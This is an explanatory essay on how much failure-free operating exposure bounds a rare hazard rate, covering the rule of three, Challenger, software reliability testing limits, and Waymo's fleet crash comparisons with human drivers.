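# How many failure-free hours show that a rare hazard is rare, and why pooled fleet hours show less than they seem to

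## Hazard rates, exposure and what zero failures can show

A robot that works beside people, the shutdown software of a chemical plant or a new type of rocket could do serious harm even if it has not done any so far. People who have to approve such a system, insure it or work near it want to know how likely that harm is, and the most readily available evidence is usually the operating record. If the record shows no harm, the harm may be very rare, or the system may not have run long enough for it to occur. Reliability engineers use a short calculation to work out which harm rates a clean record rules out.

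The calculation needs two quantities. The *hazard rate* is the expected number of harmful events of a stated kind per hour of operation, or per mile for a vehicle. *Exposure* is the number of hours or miles during which that event could have happened and would have been recorded. For a device that acts only when needed, such as a relief valve, exposure is the number of demands (times it had to act), and the rate becomes a probability of failure per demand. How the event and exposure are defined can change the answer greatly. "Serious injury" and "any contact with a person" give different rates for the same robot, and the hours it spends on its charger or alone in a locked hall don't count as exposure because it couldn't have hit anyone then.

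### Deriving the bound

If the hazard rate is a constant λ and we divide a run of T hours into n short slices, the chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/n, and the chance of no event in the whole run is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λT). A system that runs for its average interval between events (λT = 1) therefore has a 37 per cent chance of having no events. At three times that interval, the chance is 5 per cent.

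The bound comes from running this backwards. After T clean hours, find the rate at which so clean a record would have been a 1-in-20 fluke:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T = 3.00/T

At any higher rate, a record with no events would be even less likely. So 3.00/T is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound, the highest hazard rate that the record does not rule out at that confidence. Lowering the bound to a target rate λ takes 3.00/λ hours without an event.

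Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is usually stated for trials rather than hours. After n independent trials with no event, the bound on the probability per trial is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, and call it very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it, because some claimed series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients. After 30 operations with no event, the rule gives a bound of 10 per cent, already close to the exact bound of 9.5 per cent.

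A different confidence level C changes only the multiplier, which becomes −ln(1 − C). If the record contains one event, the calculation uses the probability of seeing at most one, so the condition becomes exp(−λT)(1 + λT) = 1 − C.

| Confidence | Multiplier, no events | Multiplier, one event |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| 70% | 1.20 | 2.44 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 3.89 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 4.74 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 6.64 |

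Dividing a multiplier by T gives the bound, and dividing it by the target rate gives the hours needed. The *Engineering Statistics Handbook* of NIST, the US standards institute, prints most of these multipliers for engineers who plan acceptance tests. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more hours, while a target rate ten times lower takes ten times the hours at any confidence.

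The one-event column applies only if the tester decided to permit one event before starting. A tester who sees an event in a zero-event test cannot extend the test to 4.74/λ and still claim 95 per cent confidence, because the system then gets two chances to pass. Under that policy, a system exactly at the target would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

### What the bound leaves open

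The bound 3/T is an upper limit on the hazard rate, not an estimate of it. The usual estimate, events divided by exposure, is zero after a clean record, which few people will believe on reflection. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, start from a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a proponent called the safety of some gas pipeline joints "absolute" because no one had ever reported a failure there. They prefer an estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, which follows from initially treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, consider that starting point too pessimistic for rare events and arrive at 1/(2.5n). For 1,000 clean trials, the two estimates are about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,500, and the rule-of-three bound is 1 in 333. The clean trials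 alone cannot show which estimate is better. Using the bound itself as the estimate is cautious, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such figures.

The derivation above took a rate as given and worked out the chance of the record, so 95 per cent confidence does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe. Specialists sometimes word it as if it did. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Getting from the record to the chance of a rate also requires a prior, meaning the probabilities that someone assigned to the possible rates before counting any hours.

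Suppose, for example, that every design has either a tenth of the target hazard rate λ or twice that rate, and that a design passes if it runs for 3.00/λ hours without a failure. The good designs pass 74 per cent of the time and the bad ones 0.25 per cent. If half of all designs are good, a design that passes is good with probability 99.7 per cent. If only one in a hundred is good, that probability drops to about 75 per cent, even though the test and its stated confidence are the same.

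The 95 per cent describes how often the method works over many uses. Decision Science News checked this in *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* by simulating a production line with a known defect rate, counting the number of items, n, up to the first defect, and drawing an interval from 0 to 3/n. Over 10,000 repeats at each of three defect rates, about 95 per cent of the intervals contained the true rate. When the count stopped halfway to the first defect, more than 99.7 per cent did. If the assumptions hold, a bound from a short record is safe to rely on, but it may be far above the true rate.

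### How a good system fails the test

The multiplier of 3.00 limits the accepter's risk of approving a system whose hazard rate is too high, but it does little to limit the builder's risk of having a good system rejected. If the target rate is λ₀ and the system must run for 3.00/λ₀ hours without an event, a system with true rate λ passes with probability exp(−3.00 λ/λ₀).

| True rate | Chance of passing |
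|---|---|
| Twice the target | 0.25% |
| Equal to the target | 5% |
| Half the target | 22% |
| A tenth of the target | 74% |
| About a 58th of the target | 95% |

So a system that exactly meets its requirement fails the test 19 times out of 20. Even a system ten times better than required has about a one-in-four chance of an event during the test, so a single event is fairly weak evidence that a system misses its target.

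Test planners call the chance of passing a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. Kensler (2014), in *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures*, uses the example of an imaginary military drone that must average 100 hours between failures and that its makers hope will average 200. A popular rule of thumb in US defence testing is the "three times rule" (not the rule of three). Under it, the test lasts three times the required interval, here 300 hours, and allows one failure, which gives 80 per cent confidence. A drone that averages 200 hours passes that test only about 56 per cent of the time. It would need to average 364 hours to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. *Reliability Test Planning*, from the Pentagon's operational test office DOT&E, gives a similar example, in which a test with one allowed failure and a 10 per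 cent consumer's risk has a 58 per cent producer's risk.

Kensler's remedy is a longer test that allows more failures. With 908 hours and six permitted failures, the 200-hour drone passes 83 per cent of the time, while the 100-hour drone still fails the test 80 per cent of the time. This is sensible when a failure means a repair, but when it means a serious injury, the trial would have to allow for six people being hurt. Severe hazards therefore tend to leave only the zero-event test, which a good system is more likely to fail.

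### Target rates in use

In NIST's worked examples, factory tools should run 200 or 400 hours between failures, so a test takes weeks or months. Safety targets are far stricter. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how often they may fail dangerously. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the failure-free hours that the limits in its 2010 edition imply. ISO 13849, the standard for machinery control systems, has five performance levels, a to e, which together span 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Certification guidance for large civil aircraft limits each catastrophic failure condition to about one per billion flight hours. US roads have recently had slightly more than one death per 100 million vehicle miles.

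| Benchmark | Rate | Clean exposure for a 95% bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 level 1, upper limit | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours |
| IEC 61508 level 2 and ISO 13849 level d, upper limit | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours |
| IEC 61508 level 3 and ISO 13849 level e, upper limit | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| IEC 61508 level 4, upper limit | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |
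| Catastrophic failure condition, large civil aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| Road deaths, United States | a little over 10⁻⁸ per mile | somewhat under 300 million miles |

One machine running without a break takes about 34 years to collect the 300,000 hours in the top row. The rows do not all measure the same thing. The IEC and ISO rates count dangerous failures of a safety function, many of which hurt nobody. The road figure is an observed average that automated cars can be compared with, not a limit that anyone set. Targets are easier to demonstrate for functions that act on demand. The strictest IEC level for these functions allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 demands without a failure would be enough to bound the failure rate at that level.

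A warehouse robot with a target of one serious injury per million hours needs 3 million hours without one to show that it meets the target. A hundred such robots, each running 16 hours a day, collect 584,000 hours a year and would take about five years. In that time, a fleet exactly at the target would seriously injure three people on average. For a target ten times lower, the same fleet would need about 51 years, which is longer than the robot is likely to stay in production. The wait also depends on which hours count as exposure. If the target covers only hours with a person within reach, and people are within reach a quarter of the time, the five-year wait becomes about twenty years. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, concluded from this kind of arithmetic in 1993 that testing cannot demonstrate the strictest targets. More robots would shorten the wait, provided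 that their hours can validly be pooled.

### Twenty-four flights of the Space Shuttle

The US Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

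Solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives p = 0.117, so the 24 successful flights ruled out, at 95 per cent confidence, only loss rates above about 1 in 8.5. A run of 24 flights without a loss had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was nearly certain if the managers were, so it could do little to decide between them. Supporting a loss rate of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

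In a later NASA reconstruction of the risk, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the programme's mature risk model to earlier milestones and found that the chance of losing crew and vehicle did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give that work's figure for the first flight as about 1 in 12. They also estimate that just before the Challenger flight the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. These are model results, informed by the accidents. If they are roughly right, and 1 in 12 held throughout, 24 clean flights had about a 12 per cent chance, so NASA was lucky, but not extraordinarily so. The crude bound of 1 in 8.5 would then be correct and the managers' figure wrong.

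Feynman was harsher about how reviewers at NASA often accepted a risk because earlier flights had run the same risk and come back. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the seals in the booster joints, which the design did not allow for, but officials counted the flights as evidence of safety because nobody had died.

### The assumptions

The bound holds only under five assumptions: the hazard rate is constant, events are independent, the system does not change, its operating conditions stay the same as during the record, and the record includes every event.

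The Shuttle's main engines did not have a constant failure rate. Feynman counted 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. A falling rate like this makes the bound too pessimistic about future failures, and a rate that rises with wear makes it too optimistic. Engineers can check for a trend when there are failures to compare. In an example from NIST's handbook, a prototype failed ten times in 1,500 hours. The later gap between failures was longer in 33 of the 45 possible pairs, just enough to count as improvement at 95 per cent confidence. A record with no failures has no gaps to compare, so the assumption of a constant rate has to come from engineering knowledge of the system.

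Independence requires that nothing left over from one hour, or one run, alters the chance of failure in the next. Software breaks this requirement in ways that are easy to miss. Ladkin and Littlewood cite an account of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator needs the leftover data as a seed. Some data from the previous run can therefore survive a restart.

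Small, well-meant changes can greatly alter the hazard rate. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive, more debris struck the orbiter. In the reconstruction that Benjamin and colleagues describe, this raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80 per cent. Failure-free flights from before the change were evidence only about the earlier version of the Shuttle.

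Ladkin and Littlewood are strictest about conditions. They insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the record, not just similar. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode that the supplier's logs leave out. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see the software fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old record. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. A client's record of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system therefore does not persuade them, although it is more than three times what the third IEC level needs, because they see no practical way to show that the next user's inputs will match. Adding up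 hours from different sites makes the same assumption harder to justify.

If a log records only half of the harmful events, T hours with no recorded events give an upper bound of 6/T on the true rate, instead of 3/T. A narrower definition of failure can also remove events from the log. Feynman noted that US aviation rules treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many of the Shuttle's blades but moved towards counting only complete breaks, and by that definition, Feynman wrote, no engine had yet failed.

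## The view that operating hours cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Some reliability specialists argue that even if all five assumptions hold, so that every recorded hour counts in full, nobody can collect enough hours to verify the strictest targets before someone has to decide whether to approve the system. They say a system could meet its target without anyone being able to tell from watching it run, so they are not claiming that such systems are unsafe.

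### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center start from a requirement that the chance of failure over a 10-hour mission be no more than 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Their main example is the computer that flies an aircraft. A tester runs n copies of the system, replaces any that fail and stops at the r-th failure. If the mean time to failure is μ, the test lasts μr/n hours on average, so stopping at the first failure (r = 1) gives the shortest test.

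| Copies on test | Expected length of test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A test that stops at the first failure also has a large chance of giving the wrong verdict, so a more reliable test would take longer. The zero-failure test is no quicker. At 95 per cent confidence it takes 30 billion hours, which is 3.4 million years for one copy or 342 years for 10,000. At 50 per cent confidence, one copy would still have to run for about 790,000 years.

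Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs. If a small fraction p of them trigger a fault, failures occur at random times, at a rate of p times the number of inputs per hour. The constant-rate formula therefore works for software too. For a controller that takes ten inputs a second, the requirement allows one failure in about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs.

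Butler and Finelli accept an exception. The test requires a certain number of inputs, and a tester can supply them far faster than some systems receive them in use. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test shrinks from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Flight controls cannot benefit, because they receive ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli also expect slower systems to do more computing per input, and someone has to check every answer, which can take longer than producing it.

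### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

Developers repair faults as testing finds them, so a program should become more reliable during the test. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failures so far and uses it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has yet run for long. If reliability keeps following the curve, a tester might be able to claim a very low rate without waiting to observe it.

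Butler and Finelli try this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In program A1, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over the first six bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures makes each bug about four times rarer than the one before. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the required rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

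The model saves some time. Each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before, so finding all 23 bugs in A1 would take roughly 450,000 years, compared with 1.14 million years to see one failure of a program that just meets the requirement. But to save even that much time, the tester has to believe that a line through six points continues for another 11 orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli don't think running several separately written versions and taking a vote would solve the problem either, since no feasible test could show that the versions fail independently.

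The same slowdown appears at much more ordinary levels of reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied a growth model to test failures from a command and control system. They compared the estimated mean time to the next failure with the total testing needed to reach it.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
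|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini explain this by differences in how often faults cause failures. A fault that many inputs trigger tends to appear early, and repairing it improves the program a lot. The remaining faults are slow to appear, and removing one makes little difference. In failure data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

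A repair can also make a program less reliable. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or that the bad ones average out over time. Littlewood and Strigini reject this assumption for safety-critical programs because there is no limit to the damage that one bad repair could do. They think testers can gain confidence that the last repair was harmless only by running the program for a long time afterwards and seeing no failure from it, which again means counting failure-free hours.

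### What a clean run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini then ask how likely a program is to last another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure. The answer depends on the prior, and they begin with one meant to represent ignorance, in which every failure rate λ is equally plausible. The chance of t₀ clean hours at rate λ is exp(−λt₀), so after the clean run the probability density for λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of lasting t more hours is the average of exp(−λt) over that density:

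R(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) · t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t + t₀), with λ running from zero to infinity

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of running another million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing. A 95 per cent chance of lasting a given period requires a failure-free run 19 times as long.

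The same density puts 95 per cent of the probability below 3.00/t₀. This matches the rule-of-three bound, but with this prior it is a statement about how probable the rates are. The prior is hard to defend because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as being as likely as one between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini call it rather unrealistic. A more favourable prior would reduce the number of failure-free hours needed, but they calculate that an observer who expects a median life of a million hours after 1,000 hours without failure must have expected nearly that beforehand.

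### A sensible target that nobody can confirm

Littlewood and Strigini think a required failure rate can be meaningful even if no test can check it. If a critical system has a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. They consider this a reasonable requirement because each aircraft is likely to have many such systems.

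The history of the 10⁻⁹ figure supports this view. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the figure to the British certification standard for Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

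The fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example must fly about 100 million hours in all to give their figure of 0.1. If 100 failure conditions each occurred at exactly the target rate, that fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes, so the target cannot be relaxed much. Yet if one of those failures never occurred in all 100 million hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target. Confirming the target would take thirty such fleets, all flying their whole lives without that failure. The target is therefore useful for deciding how safe a design has to be, even though operation will not show whether a particular design meets it.

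### Miles for a driverless car

The best-known recent version of the argument concerns driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

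Developers usually hope to do better than human drivers, and showing that takes far more driving.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for the 100-car fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate below the human rate, if the true rate is 20% lower and the test detects this half the time | 5 billion | 225 years |
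| The same, if the test detects it 80% of the time | 11 billion | 518 years |
| Death rate below the human rate, if the true rate is only 5% lower and the test detects this 80% of the time | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

These mileages are so large because the comparison needs enough deaths to be reliable. Over 5 billion miles, a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have about 43 deaths, against 54 at the human rate. A smaller difference could too easily be due to chance. At 11 billion miles the figures are about 99 and 124. A trial before public release would therefore have to include dozens of deaths to show that the cars save lives. The human death rate used for comparison also changes during the trial. The US rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and Kalra and Paddock expect that better vehicle design could continue to lower it.

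Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. He read off RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock give 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, and agree that crash rates are the only thing that test driving might establish. Thomas (2016), replying to Bishop on the list, added that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

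Bishop is right that this makes the test feasible, but his figure assumes no crashes. Google's cars had already had 11 in their 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to require a report to the state. And a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

### How far the limit can move

In these arguments, "infeasible" is a judgement about money, time and the number of machines. Kalra and Paddock assumed 100 cars. On the same schedule, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks and 5 billion miles in a little over two years. Their conclusion is sound for a trial fleet before release, which is how they state it, but much weaker for a product already on the road in large numbers.

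Testing many copies at once does less to overcome Butler and Finelli's conclusion, because their requirement allows a much lower failure rate. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 2,700 times the rate they allow. With 10,000 copies, the car test is therefore fairly quick, but their test would still take over a century.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, deny that they ever set a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, although many people have read one into this literature, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They call the idea that the same limits apply to all systems absurd. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation supports a given claim at a given confidence, and to let readers judge whether that much was feasible. Feasibility depends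 on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it, and what engineers already know about similar systems. Some safety systems in nuclear plants could in principle consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control runs on vast networks of interacting programs.

They also accept that cheaper computing has moved the limit, because testers can now run a program on huge numbers of simulated inputs. A million simulated copies running in parallel would, in theory, cut Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years to a little over one year. But as the statistical problem shrinks, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the software that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. If that software cannot detect a certain kind of failure, the test will record no failures of that kind, however long it runs.

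Requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the EPR, a reactor then proposed for Britain, had to have a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁹ per demand. The requirement for Sizewell B, a British reactor of twenty years earlier, had been 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, the number of failure-free demands needed for 95 per cent confidence rose from 30 million to 3 billion. They still think that some requirements are out of reach before a system enters service. This claim is more modest than the one others had attributed to them, but it is stronger because anyone can check it for a particular system by comparing the exposure it needs with the exposure it can get.

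### Certifying software without a number

Civil aviation largely accepts the arithmetic and therefore sets no required failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour does not cover software faults. They quote a draft of the second revision of DO-178, the industry's software guidelines. Its drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining in software after checking, and concluded that none gave results "in which confidence can be placed to the level required". The guidelines therefore set out good practice for developing, checking and documenting software, rather than a failure rate that the finished program must meet.

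The FAA still takes this approach. Its 2024 guidance notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states it could be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may instead use *development assurance*, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

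Littlewood and Strigini summed up the position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, certifying the system by some other, insufficient method. They later acknowledged that some people called this a caricature, but they supported it with a calculation. Suppose a development method has produced a system that met its target in each of n past projects. With no prior knowledge of the method, the chance that the next project also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten leave a 1-in-12 chance that the next system misses its target. Few methods can show even that record, because confirming each past success would have taken more operating hours than anyone has.

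The FAA defends its approach by saying that it has worked. It has kept the probability figures from the Concorde programme because service experience has shown that the resulting aircraft systems are acceptably safe. That experience covers far more flying than any test programme could, but it is evidence about the whole approach, including backup systems and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. It does not show that a particular new computer program fails less than once in a billion hours.

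In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described a continuing dispute over whether probabilities belong in this field. Some engineers they respect firmly oppose using them, because they think it infeasible to put a probability on design faults. These engineers want better assurance practices without numbers. Others cite arguments like Littlewood and Strigini's to defend DO-178B, saying that it was right to certify software without demonstrating 10⁻⁹ because no such demonstration is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini agree with neither group. They point out that comparing two sets of practices means arguing about which one makes accidents rarer, which is already an argument about probabilities. They also complain that the industry has collected little of the evidence that could settle that argument, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" of a program later turns out to be false.

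They want regulators to be open when the evidence for a system falls short of its target. A regulator can then refuse to approve the system, or approve it while admitting that confidence is limited. A regulator can also set a less strict requirement for the first years of operation, but they want that treated as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

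## The view that large fleets now supply enough hours

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 12.5 years is for a fleet of 100 test cars. Google's driverless-car project has since become Waymo, a taxi company with about 4,000 vehicles in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five cities, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub*. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, that is about 10.9 million hours, more than three times the hours needed to show that the warehouse robot meets its target of one serious injury per million hours.

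Some road-safety officials think people should now judge the technology by records of this size. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said driverless cars "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by overreactions to a single viral video.

### Counting harm directly

An engineer who predicts harm from a design has to list the ways it can go wrong, estimate the probability of each and decide which could happen together. The prediction leaves out anything the engineer did not think of. A fleet record doesn't require such a list because it includes any injury that occurs, whether the cause was a faulty camera, a software error, bad advice from a remote operator or a strange reaction by the driver behind. It also includes the combined effect of all the protective layers, so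 nobody has to assume that they fail independently.

Other drivers' reactions are especially hard to predict from the design. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A cautious car that stops often might make such crashes more likely, and a test of the driving software alone could easily miss this. Waymo's crash count includes them regardless of fault. It lists 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 169 expected for human drivers over the same distance, so any such effect has not cancelled out the safety benefit.

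The count still misses some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it excludes this crash. Police data also leave out human-driven vehicles that nothing touched, so the contact rule applies to both sides, but it could still favour a car that is more likely than a human driver to stop in a bad place.

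### The human benchmark

The human crash rates come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the researchers also weight the human rate by how much Waymo drives in each part of a county. These adjustments matter because crash rates differ so much between cities, with a benchmark for crashes with a reported injury of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers describe the method in peer-reviewed papers, including one by Kusano and colleagues (2025) that covered 56.7 million miles.

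The benchmarks for human drivers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars enter the human total, but when a Waymo collides with a human driver, only the Waymo enters the fleet's total. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, the US as a whole had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the first figure would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

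Waymo takes its crash data from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. It counts an injury to anyone in the crash, including people outside the Waymo. It counts a crash as causing serious injury only if a police report also rates someone as incapacitated or killed. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for this. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favourable to Waymo.

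### What the mileage can settle

Multiplying the human rate for an outcome by the fleet's miles gives the number of events expected from human drivers over the same distance. This is a quick check on whether the fleet has driven enough miles for a comparison. By the rule of three, even a fleet with no events has been shown to do better than human drivers only if that number is at least three. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are Poisson limits on Waymo's count and treat the human rate as exactly known.

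| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain any of these differences, so the remaining doubt is whether the comparison is fair. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The serious-injury count could rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time, but even 30 serious crashes would be significantly fewer than 58. With three serious crashes, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.7 per million hours if the cars average 25 miles per hour, which would meet the warehouse robot's target.

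The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the reduction in each is listed on its hub as 100 per cent. Human drivers would have had about 10 in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. By the rule of three, this is enough to show that Waymo's rate is below the human rate in Los Angeles, by a comfortable margin, and in Austin, by a narrow one. It is not enough in Atlanta, where a fleet with the human rate would have no serious crashes about 15 per cent of the time.

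The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. That is a reduction of 68 per cent, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent if the human rate is treated as exact. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, so only the crash counts are independent of the company.

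Critics cited by Infobae say the comparison with human drivers might mostly show that automatic emergency braking works, because the average human-driven car is older than a Waymo and some human drivers are distracted. Waymo describes an insurance study of 25 million miles which suggests that the age of the cars matters little. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody can make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo may therefore be much safer than the present mix of drivers but not much safer than sober, attentive ones.

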